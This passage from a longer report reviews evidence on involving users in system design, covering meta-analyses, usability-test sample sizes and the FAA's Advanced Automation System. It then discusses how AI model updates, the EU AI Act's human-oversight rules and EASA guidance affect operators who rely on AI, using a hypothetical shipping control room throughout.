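Most of the improvements in Booher's report came from specialists. Advocates of an early start also want end users to take part until the system is in service. Researchers have studied user involvement for decades, mainly in office software. They have found that people tend to be more satisfied with a system they helped to develop, but there is less evidence that the system works better or costs less.

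### Forms of involvement

"User involvement" can mean very different things. Suppose the imaginary shipping company wants ships' officers to help with its control room.

| Form | What the officers do | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Answer questions in interviews or surveys | Listen, though it can ignore the answers |
| Prototype testing | Try tasks on a mock-up while specialists watch | Decide which of the problems to fix |
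| Membership of the design team | Work beside the designers for months | Deal with objections as they arise |
| A vote or veto | Approve or reject the design at agreed points | Persuade the officers or change the design |

*A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) describes an older scale of user involvement by Ives and Olson. The scale includes "symbolic" involvement, in which a company asks users for advice and ignores it. At the high end, users pay for the development from their own budget.

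The timing of user involvement also matters. A company that interviews officers for a week before concept freeze has involved users early, while one that also has them test each prototype and report problems in service has involved them continuously. Both could truthfully tell a customer that they "involved users from the start".

The company must also choose between representative users and selected experts. A captain with thirty years at sea knows more about what can go wrong, but a newly trained operator will have trouble with things that the captain no longer notices. After two years on the design team, the captain will also know the system too well to show whether other people can use it. Of the 87 studies that Bano and Zowghi reviewed, only two discussed how to identify the right users.

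### What the reviews found

Bano and Zowghi reviewed 87 studies published between 1980 and 2012 and sorted them by whether each concluded that user involvement helped, hurt or had an uncertain effect on the system's success. The counts are 59, 7 and 21 in the body of the paper, but 52, 12 and 23 in its abstract. The abstract of their earlier conference paper, *User involvement in software development and system success*, also gives 59, 7 and 21. They do not explain the difference. The share of favourable studies is 68 per cent by the first count and 60 per cent by the second.

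A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of the effect. The results also seem to depend on the research method. Of the 46 surveys, 31 (67 per cent) were favourable, compared with about 40 per cent of the case studies. In a survey, the same person may rate both their own involvement and the system, so someone who is generally pleased with their employer may give high marks for both. Two earlier reviews, covering 22 and 19 studies, found favourable results in only 36 and 37 per cent of them.

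In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, a meta-analysis, He and King (2008) combined the effect sizes measured in 82 studies and concluded that participation is "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It improved attitudes and behaviour, such as satisfaction and willingness to use the system, more than productivity, which includes team performance and project quality. He and King suspected that much of the effect on attitudes came from academics' and consultants' emphasis on participation.

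Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, reported more favourable results. Of the 146 links they examined between pairs of factors, such as participation and satisfaction, only 14 were negative, even though they counted a study as negative if it contained a single negative correlation. However, satisfaction made up about half of the success measures in their collection.

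Schermann and Merz (2018), in *User participation in information systems projects*, drew on the most data, 226 studies covering 42,330 projects, and concluded that participation is necessary but not sufficient for better results. Projects with plenty of user participation have failed, so it is easy to accept that participation is not sufficient. It is harder to establish from correlations that participation is necessary, because that would mean projects cannot improve their results without it.

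These reviews agree partly because they share evidence. Bano and Zowghi found that 41 of their 87 studies were also in Abelein and Paech's collection. The studies also define involvement differently. In some, it means a feeling that the system is important, which a user can have without doing anything for the project. Saleem (1996), in *An Empirical Test of the Contingency Approach to User Participation*, criticised earlier studies for poorly measuring how much influence users had over the design. If researchers treat answering a questionnaire and having a veto as the same thing, they can't learn much about the effect of either from the average.

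### Satisfaction is easier to show than savings

Kujala (2002), in *User Studies*, reviewed field studies and qualitative and quantitative research, and found clear evidence that early involvement makes users and customers more satisfied. The effects on development time and cost were unclear. In one study, projects that relied on users as their main source of information needed fewer rounds of work and usually took less time and money. In other studies, users asked for changes late in the project, or designers had to settle disputes between groups of users.

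Kujala then tried a quick method of visiting and interviewing users in four case studies at five companies, whose products included lifts and weather instruments. The visits produced useful information in a short time and at fairly low cost. This is encouraging for a manager who can spare only a few weeks, although Kujala had developed the method being tested.

People who helped to design a system may be more satisfied with it even if the design is no better, either because they helped to make it or because they learned enough about its limits to expect less from it. This is still a benefit, since operators who accept a system may learn it more willingly. But acceptance is a less useful measure of success for control-room operators, who have to use the system whether they like it or not. The shipping company mainly needs to know whether operators notice a drifting ship in time.

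There is also little evidence about when to involve users. Bano and Zowghi found no convincing evidence that involvement works best at any particular stage. Many researchers recommend the requirements stage, but Bano and Zowghi's *Users' involvement in requirements engineering and system success* notes that few have checked. The case for involving users early therefore rests mostly on the cost of late changes, and the reported cost ratios vary widely.

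### Twenty-nine projects in which participation went badly

Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues reported the best-known negative result in *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects* (1996). They followed 29 commercial software projects in Germany and German-speaking Switzerland, with 200 participants. Eight projects had a user representative on the team. In another eleven, at least a third of the team dealt with users, and in the remaining ten, contact with users was rare. The researchers also used five questions to measure how much the developers cared about users.

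Six to twelve months later, team members rated how their projects were going. The table shows the correlations between these ratings and the two earlier measures. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that projects with more participation, or more concern for users, tended to get lower ratings.

| Later rating | Correlation with user participation | Correlation with concern for users |
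|---|---|---|
| Overall success | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| On time and within budget | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Innovation | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| Flexibility | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Team effectiveness | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| Ease of changing the software | −0.34 | −0.11 |

For participation, the results on time and budget and on ease of changing the software were not statistically significant. The study is also small, with only 25 projects rated for overall success, so the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.09 and −0.73.

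Heinbokel and colleagues doubted the alternative explanation that projects in trouble had turned to users for help, because most of the user representatives had joined early. The projects with more participation were not noticeably larger either. In interviews, people described difficulties that participation had caused. Users' ideas became more sophisticated as the work went on, so they asked for changes that were hard to make by then. In one project, users asked for a new style of interface late in development because they had just seen it in another program. In another, a representative demanded changes just as the developers wanted to start testing. Some users feared for their jobs and had little reason to help.

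Most of the people who rated the projects were developers and team leaders, and only about a tenth of participants were user representatives. Heinbokel and colleagues did not measure whether the software was useful or easy to use. A developer may reasonably call a project less successful if users keep interrupting it, even if the interruptions lead to better software. The researchers accepted that user participation might be harder for developers but still better for users.

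Dropouts may also have affected the result. Three projects with little user contact did not take part in the second round. If they dropped out because they were failing, their absence would have made low user participation look better than it was.

Even so, the study is a useful warning that a representative on the design team who can object at any time, with no agreed way of deciding which objections matter, can slow a project down without improving it. The shipping company could reduce this risk by showing officers a working prototype early, so that their new ideas come while the design is still easy to change.

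The value of participation probably depends on the project too. According to Kujala, McKeen and Guimaraes (1997) found in *Successful Strategies for User Participation in Systems Development* that users need to be much more involved when the task or system is complex. That would favour involving users in highly automated systems, although the measure of success was again satisfaction.

### When people misjudge what helps them

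Users can also be wrong about whether a tool improves their work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice tried to measure how AI tools affect the speed of experienced programmers.

The first experiment ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers who worked on major open-source projects listed 246 tasks they needed to do, most of which would take an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

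These programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster, so a survey would have recorded a success. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with it, but the programmer would have remembered it as closer to 80. Because tasks were randomly assigned, it is unlikely that the AI tasks were harder. The result applies to a small group of experts using early-2025 tools on code they already knew well.

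Those tools are now badly out of date, and METR has struggled to repeat the measurement. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, but more people refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate how much it helps. METR therefore considers the new data unreliable. In a statement quoted in the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much.

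The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second experiment's data and estimated that AI made the work 6 per cent faster overall and 12 per cent faster on tasks that programmers had expected it to speed up substantially. These estimates have the same selection problem, but they suggest that users may know where a tool helps most even if they misjudge how much it helps.

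METR's result shows why a project should record both users' opinions and their performance. If officers prefer one alarm display but respond faster with another, the shipping company needs to know both before it chooses. METR was not testing user involvement, though, and its result does not show that users' opinions are usually wrong.

### How many users does a test need?

Watching people use a prototype reveals problems that they might not mention in an interview. The number of people needed depends on how often each problem appears. Let *L* be the chance that a test with one user reveals a particular problem. As with the rare rash in the Utah pilot, the chance that *n* independent users all miss it is (1 − *L*)^*n*. If every problem has the same *L*, the share of problems that the test should find is:

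Share found = 1 − (1 − *L*)^*n*

Usability specialists often set *L* at 0.31. Five users then find 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84 per cent, of the problems. This is the basis for the common advice to test with five people. If *L* is 0.1, five users find only about 41 per cent.

| Chance that one user reveals a problem | 5 users | 10 users | 15 users | 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
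| 0.10 | 41% | 65% | 79% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 18% | 26% | 45% |

In a simple program, almost every user goes through the same few screens, so testers soon find a confusing button. A complex automated system usually has a lower *L* because many of its problems appear only in particular circumstances. Suppose the control room has a fault that confuses half of the operators who encounter it, but only when a radio link fails while they are dealing with another ship. If those circumstances occur in one test session in five, *L* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The company would need to test 18 operators to have the same chance of finding this fault as it would have with five users if *L* were 0.31.

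Making the radio link fail in every session would be cheaper. *L* would then rise to 0.5, and five operators would have a 97 per cent chance of revealing the fault. For rare problems, choosing the right situations to test can therefore reveal more than recruiting extra people, but only if someone thinks of those situations. Boeing's simulator tests left out most of the alarms that would accompany an MCAS failure, so adding more pilots would not have shown how crews coped with them.

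Using an average value of *L* can also overstate how many problems a test will find. Suppose half of the problems have an *L* of 0.52 and the other half an *L* of 0.1, which makes the average 0.31. Five users would find about 97 per cent of the first group and 41 per cent of the second. That is 69 per cent overall, compared with the 84 per cent calculated from the average. Most of the missed problems would be those that appear rarely, and in a safety-critical system these may be the most serious.

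Different kinds of users need separate tests. A supervisor and a remote engineer may use different screens, so testing five people spread across both jobs is not a five-person test of either. *Human Factors in Discovery Phase of TRLs and HRLs* (Jefferson and Baweja, 2023), a paper about AI tools, repeats a recommendation to interview three to five experts in each role for about 90 minutes. That is a sensible number for learning how people work before anyone builds the tool, but a test with so few users would miss most problems with an *L* of 0.1. The paper also offers a checklist for this early work but doesn't test whether teams that use it build better tools.

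The formula also applies only to finding problems. Showing that people can use the system reliably requires many more participants. If all five operators in a test stop a drifting ship in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### The Advanced Automation System

The Advanced Automation System, the programme that the FAA attempted before STARS, is a difficult case for people who think that more involvement is always better. Teams of air traffic controllers took part in its development, yet its estimated cost tripled. According to GAO, the estimates rose as follows:

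| Year | Estimated development cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $2.5 billion | 1996 |
| 1988, when IBM won the contract | $4.8 billion | 1998 |
| 1994, when the FAA restructured the programme | Up to $7.6 billion | As late as 2003 |

By 1994 the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion. GAO calculated that later projects could use $1.1 billion of this work and that the remaining $1.5 billion was wasted.

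GAO does not divide the increase by cause, so its account does not show how much the controllers' requests contributed. The FAA later relaxed or dropped some requirements because they were adding unnecessary cost, but these seem to have come mostly from other ambitions. For example, the FAA had wanted the system to fail for no more than three seconds a year, a limit 2,400 times stricter than the two hours allowed for existing equipment. This was one reason it planned two consoles for each position instead of one. It later relaxed the limit to five minutes a year.

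Other requirements came from a plan to merge more than 200 control facilities into 23. If one of the 23 failed, the rest would have to take over its traffic, so the FAA asked for an elaborate shared backup. It also wanted electronic versions of the paper strips on which controllers record flight details, partly to make airspace easier to rearrange. These proved too difficult and expensive. GAO attributes none of these requirements to controllers.

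Controllers' involvement does seem to have caused some of the trouble. In September 1994 MITRE, a research organisation that advises the FAA, reported on the human factors lessons of the programme. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General summarises its five recommendations:

- Use prototypes more effectively, so that developers understand what users need.
- Use teams of controllers at the right time and in the right way, to avoid alienating controllers, expensive redesigns and weaknesses in the system.
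- Bring human factors specialists into the whole of development.
- Collect objective data to check the opinions of both controllers and specialists.
- Set up a way to weigh the ideal design for users against what is technically and financially possible.

The second recommendation implies that poor use of controller teams led to redesigns, but the summary doesn't give the cost of those redesigns. These documents therefore don't show whether controllers' requests account for a large or small part of the $5.1 billion increase. Nearly half of the increase had appeared by the time IBM won the contract, after a four-year design competition.

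MITRE did not recommend involving controllers less. Its advice would help the shipping company respond if its officers asked for a separate screen for every ship. The company could build a mock-up and measure whether operators notice a drifting ship sooner with the extra screens. If they do, someone with authority over the budget would decide whether the improvement is worth the money and explain the decision to the officers. The officers would have real influence over the design without having to weigh its cost.

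The last recommendation is the easiest to neglect while users and engineers still agree. Once they disagree, a new procedure is harder to settle on because each side can see whom it would favour. The FAA had MITRE's report for two years before signing the STARS contract, but still started the programme without a formal process for resolving disputes over human factors.

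## Do AI systems that change after release need a different approach?

Once the FAA and its controllers had settled a dispute over a display, the display stayed that way until somebody decided to change it. Disputes over an AI system are harder to settle because the developer may replace the model every few weeks, and the new model may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to discuss.

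### What is different about AI

Engineers write the rules of a conventional alarm, such as "sound if the ship is more than 20 metres off its track". For a machine-learning system, they train a model on examples, and its behaviour depends on the examples they choose. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of regulators that requirements may not fully describe such behaviour. It added that the behaviour can be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or the model itself. The imaginary shipping company can require its system to detect 95 per cent of drifting ships, but an operator still won't know which 5 per cent it will miss.

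General-purpose models are also used for tasks that nobody planned. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes an invented company that gives all its staff a chat assistant, which people in the personnel department start using to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Nobody has done a task analysis of this use, because nobody decided to automate any part of hiring. CERRE is a European research centre on regulation, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the work.

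The older problems of automation remain, including poor monitoring and loss of skill. Updates add another problem, because people who work with a system learn where it tends to fail, and a new version can suddenly make that knowledge wrong.

### How a better model can make a team worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of an AI that predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital soon after discharge. Over a year, a doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

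Suppose a doctor uses an AI system for 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, and the doctor checks those patients' cases and catches every mistake. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but all are on elderly patients, whose cases the doctor no longer checks. The doctor's wrong decisions rise from 0 to 20 even though the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the same idea to people and measure it with a score:

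Compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the hospital example, the old version was correct for 950 patients and the new one is correct for 930 of those, so compatibility is about 98 per cent. An update with a high score can still cause a serious problem if the new mistakes occur in cases that people have stopped checking.

#### The experiment

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they sorted boxes as defective or not with help from an AI called Marvin. For each box, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or ask for the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and asking for the correct one earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as getting blue squares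 wrong.

Halfway through the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new kinds of mistake, and their results improved. Others got an update that made Marvin fail on boxes it used to get right. They did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its pattern of mistakes again.

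I used the payment rules to calculate how large the effect could be. The table shows the results for a worker who knows the old pattern perfectly, assuming that an incompatible update puts all of Marvin's mistakes on boxes the worker trusts.

| Version of Marvin | Wrong answers accepted per 100 boxes | Earnings per 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 80% accurate | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, 85% accurate | 0 | $3.20, rising to $3.40 |
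| Incompatible update, 85% accurate, before relearning | 15 | $0.20 |
| Incompatible update, 85% accurate, after relearning | 0 | $3.40 |

The loss is temporary, and in the game it was short because workers saw the result after every box. A doctor may have to wait weeks to find out whether a patient returns, and a control-room operator may go months without seeing the kind of case that has changed. But workers in the game had no expertise to draw on, whereas a doctor might notice that a recommendation looked odd.

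#### Can developers prevent it?

An updated model can get cases wrong that the previous version got right, because ordinary training takes no account of the earlier version's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model better at ranking cases by risk, but the new versions were right on only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases the old ones had got right. Few developers would release a model trained on 200 examples, so routine updates to a mature product should be less disruptive than the updates in this experiment.

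To address this, the researchers add an extra penalty during training for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. If the penalty has a weight of 1, such a mistake counts twice as much as any other. They found that developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could make the model noticeably less accurate.

Different people also learn to trust a system in different kinds of cases. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapted updates to individual users. It tested eight versions of the method on one data set. On average, the worst version made the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy 6 per cent worse, and the best made it 10 per cent better. The "users" were groups in the data, such as husbands and unmarried people, so the test shows how the training method performs but not how people would respond.

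### An eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

Surprises can also arise without an update. Google developed a system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The fieldwork took eight months and covered two provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

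Before the AI arrived, nurses examined the photographs and sent them to an eye specialist for review. Beede and colleagues report that nurses varied in how well they could assess the photographs, so the clinics had good reason to want help. But the AI needed better photographs than the clinics could always produce. Problems with lighting, rejected images and patients' travel emerged only once the clinics were using it.

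Rejecting a poor photograph is more sensible than guessing. But if a nurse screens 50 patients in a day and the detector rejects one photograph in five, ten patients need another photograph or a trip to a specialist. The detector's accuracy figure would not include them, because it gave them no result. An earlier evaluation of such an algorithm in Thailand's screening programme also left out ungradable photographs, because it analysed 25,326 "gradable" images.

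Advocates of early work and advocates of early release can both cite this study in support. A specialist who spent a day with a nurse before the engineers set the quality threshold would probably have noticed the lighting, but might have taken longer to discover how rejections affected patients. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Emma Beede recommends diverse perspectives during design and studies in real clinics before a system is widely deployed.

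Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, later tested a detector on patients in Thailand's health system. It identified 91.4 per cent of patients whose sight was at risk, compared with 84.8 per cent for retina specialists, and was about as good as the specialists at clearing patients whose sight was not at risk. So an AI can be highly accurate even where it is hard to fit into a clinic's work. Neither study compared clinics whose nurses had helped design the detector with clinics whose nurses had not, so neither can show how much involving nurses earlier would have helped.

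### Do 80 per cent of AI projects fail?

People who call for more attention to users often quote a claim that 80 per cent of AI projects fail. RAND, an American research organisation, repeated it in a 2024 study of why such projects go wrong. The study used interviews, which can show what people think caused a failure but not how often projects fail. To measure the failure rate, researchers would need a list of projects that started, a definition of failure and a record of each project's outcome.

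The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. Suppose that out of 100 projects, companies stop 30 after testing a cheap prototype, release 20 that staff soon abandon, and release 30 that stay in use but save less money than planned. The other 20 meet all their targets. The failure rate is 20 per cent if only abandoned systems count, 50 per cent if stopped prototypes count too, and 80 per cent if disappointing savings also count. The two higher rates treat stopped prototypes as failures, although advocates of early user testing recommend stopping a bad idea after a cheap test.

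### Human Readiness Levels for AI

A Human Readiness Level (HRL) applies to one version of a system, so the scale is awkward to apply to a system that is updated often. In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) propose keeping the nine levels but giving each one two exit criteria, a technical one for the model and its data and a social one for the people who use it.

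The example is a model that helps a maintenance department decide which jobs to do first. Engineers, technicians and managers had been making this decision from a large collection of failure records, which they interpreted differently. The table paraphrases the criteria for five of the levels.

| HRL | Technical criterion | Social criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the records the model needs | Study each group's tasks and ability to use AI tools |
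| 3 | Select possible models and plan experiments to compare them | Decide how staff will learn that a job is urgent |
| 5 | Compare the model's results with experts' judgements in a simulated setting | Have staff set priorities with a prototype in a simulation |
| 7 | Measure accuracy and errors on live records | Have staff use the final system for routine and emergency work |
| 9 | Monitor performance and check for bias | Review privacy, fairness and transparency |

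This should help a team of data scientists who would otherwise look only at accuracy. But it makes the gap between human and technical readiness harder to see, and a separate scale was meant to expose that gap. A low rating may now mean either that nobody has tested the system with users or that the model is inaccurate. One criterion at HRL 8 is also hard to apply, because it requires a project to have "completed" ongoing monitoring and periodic updating.

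Yalim and Handley want projects to revisit the rating after every "significant update" and whenever people's roles or ways of working change. They suggest giving each version a model card, a short document describing the model's performance and limits, and extending it to cover usability and trust. They admit that deciding which updates are significant is subjective, especially for a system that learns continuously, and that such a system's behaviour may drift unnoticed between reviews. Their maintenance example illustrates the method but does not test it.

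#### What should trigger a new rating?

It would be better to judge a change by what the operator now has to do or know differently. The number of changed lines of code is a poor guide, because retraining can alter the system's behaviour without changing any. The table shows one way to do this using the existing levels.

| What changed | Where to resume the human factors work |
|---|---|
| Different users, equipment or purpose | HRL 1, reusing earlier work where it still applies |
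| The AI makes a decision that an operator used to make | HRL 3, with a new task analysis and function allocation |
| New mistakes in situations where operators rely on the AI | HRL 5, with new trials by representative users |
| No new mistakes in stored scenarios, and the same tasks and screens | Keep the rating, but record the new version |

Suppose the shipping company keeps 500 recorded situations for testing its drift alarm. The old version handled 450 correctly and the new one handles 465. The new version has fixed 45 old mistakes but introduced 30 new ones, 25 of them in fog, where operators have come to rely on the alarm. The company should run trials in simulated fog before it installs the update. If the new version had fixed 15 mistakes and introduced none, it would have the same accuracy and could probably keep its rating.

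The company should also compare each version with the one its operators last trained on, not just with the previous release. If monthly updates each keep 98 per cent of the previous version's correct answers, only about 78 per cent of the original correct answers will remain after a year, even though no single change looks serious. This assumes that the losses are spread evenly and that later updates do not restore them.

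A stored test cannot detect a change in the outside world, such as a new kind of fishing boat. The company needs records from the control room to notice such changes. If operators start overriding the alarm more often, or stop overriding it altogether, somebody should find out why, even if the software hasn't changed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and some medical devices. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Before release, the provider must build in suitable safeguards, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

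The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop

The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A stop button helps only if the operator knows when to press it. An update can make an overseer's understanding out of date, but Article 14 does not mention updates.

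#### When the duties begin

Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

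Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to delay a major improvement or describe it as minor.

#### When an update counts as a new system

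A provider must use a conformity assessment to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, providers carry out this assessment themselves. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning in service, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in the original assessment.

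The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment. Many ordinary updates are harder to classify. CERRE imagines a hiring tool that a company retrains on the past year's applications, which slightly changes how well it works for different groups. In another version, the company uses vendor-supplied settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions in June 2026.

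CERRE's hospital example shows why examining each product separately may not be enough. One AI estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it, within limits declared in advance, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores that mean something slightly different, so its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. It may be that neither vendor has made a substantial modification, but a nurse who relied on the alarms is now working with a different system.

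### Aviation's approach

Aviation regulators give users a larger part in the design. In the 2024 edition of its AI concept paper, EASA asks a company seeking approval to list the end users, describe their tasks and document how it divides those tasks between people and AI. The company must include scenarios in which the AI performs badly. It should also involve end users' representatives in planning, design, testing and approval, and record how it used their contributions. EASA's guidance is much more specific than Article 14, which does not require providers to consult users.

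The paper classifies systems by how much authority the user keeps. At Level 1, the AI only supplies information or advice. At Level 2, it can decide and act while a person supervises. For example, it could continue an automatic landing that the pilot is free to abandon. At Level 3, the person has limited authority or none. The 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels, and only models that are "frozen" at approval and don't learn in service. Freezing the model makes it much easier to know which version pilots tested, but improvements have to wait for a controlled change.

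EASA published a proposed new edition in June 2026 that covers Level 3, including operations in which the user is remote or absent. It set a deadline of 12 August for comments from companies and other interested parties. In a separate proposal from November 2025, EASA drafted specifications for meeting the AI Act's requirements in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that this proposal covers human factors and ethics as well as technical assurance. The AI Act's high-risk requirements affect aviation mainly through such sector rules, because EU law obliges the writers of aviation rules to take them into account.

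In its 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Relying on such verification is reasonable for a tool that produces a monthly report, but because people are poor monitors, it would be risky for one that produces hundreds of recommendations a day.

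The two sets of rules divide the work as follows:

| Stage | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EASA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Design and approval | Design for oversight, specify measures for the deployer, assess conformity and declare any planned learning | Identify users and tasks, allocate functions, involve users' representatives and freeze the model |
| After release | Train and support overseers, monitor the system and reassess it after a substantial modification | Monitor for declining performance, changing data, misuse and unexpected behaviour, and manage changes |

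### Cheap prototypes and approvals that expire

AI makes some early user testing easier. A designer can ask a model for a working mock-up of an alarm screen, try it with an operator the same day and throw it away. METR's finding that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers on familiar code is weak evidence about throwaway mock-ups like this. The cost of building a prototype is therefore a weaker excuse for delaying user testing until the design is nearly fixed.

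Developers can test how people work with an AI before it exists by having a hidden person play its part. In the laboratory study *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert controlled a supposed AI teammate. Teams with this teammate still performed worse than all-human teams. There was no significant difference on easy tasks, so a project that tested only those could have missed the problem.

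A mock-up is much less useful for teaching people when to trust the finished model, because they have to see that model make mistakes. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator who sees 20 random cases has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. At 98 per cent accuracy, the chance rises to 67 per cent. Testers therefore need to include known failures deliberately, but they can't include failures nobody has discovered. Jefferson and Baweja advise teams to ask before development whether users will be able to tell when the tool may fail. Asking this at the concept stage takes little effort, but a team has to answer it again for each new model.

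Frequent updates weaken the case for a single approval more than they weaken the case for starting early. Sensors, staffing, the means of taking control and the basic division of work can outlast dozens of models, so early work on them keeps its value. Operators' knowledge of a model's mistakes may be out of date after the next release, and concept-stage work cannot supply that knowledge in advance.

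The shipping company could run fewer trials by grouping its updates. If each trial takes ten operators half a day, monthly updates require 60 operator-days a year and quarterly ones require 20. But a quarterly schedule could leave a known fault in service for three months, so the company would need a faster process for urgent safety fixes. It could install such a fix on one ship first and have operators check every decision the system makes for a few days, much as Utah's acne pilot returns to full human review after serious harm.
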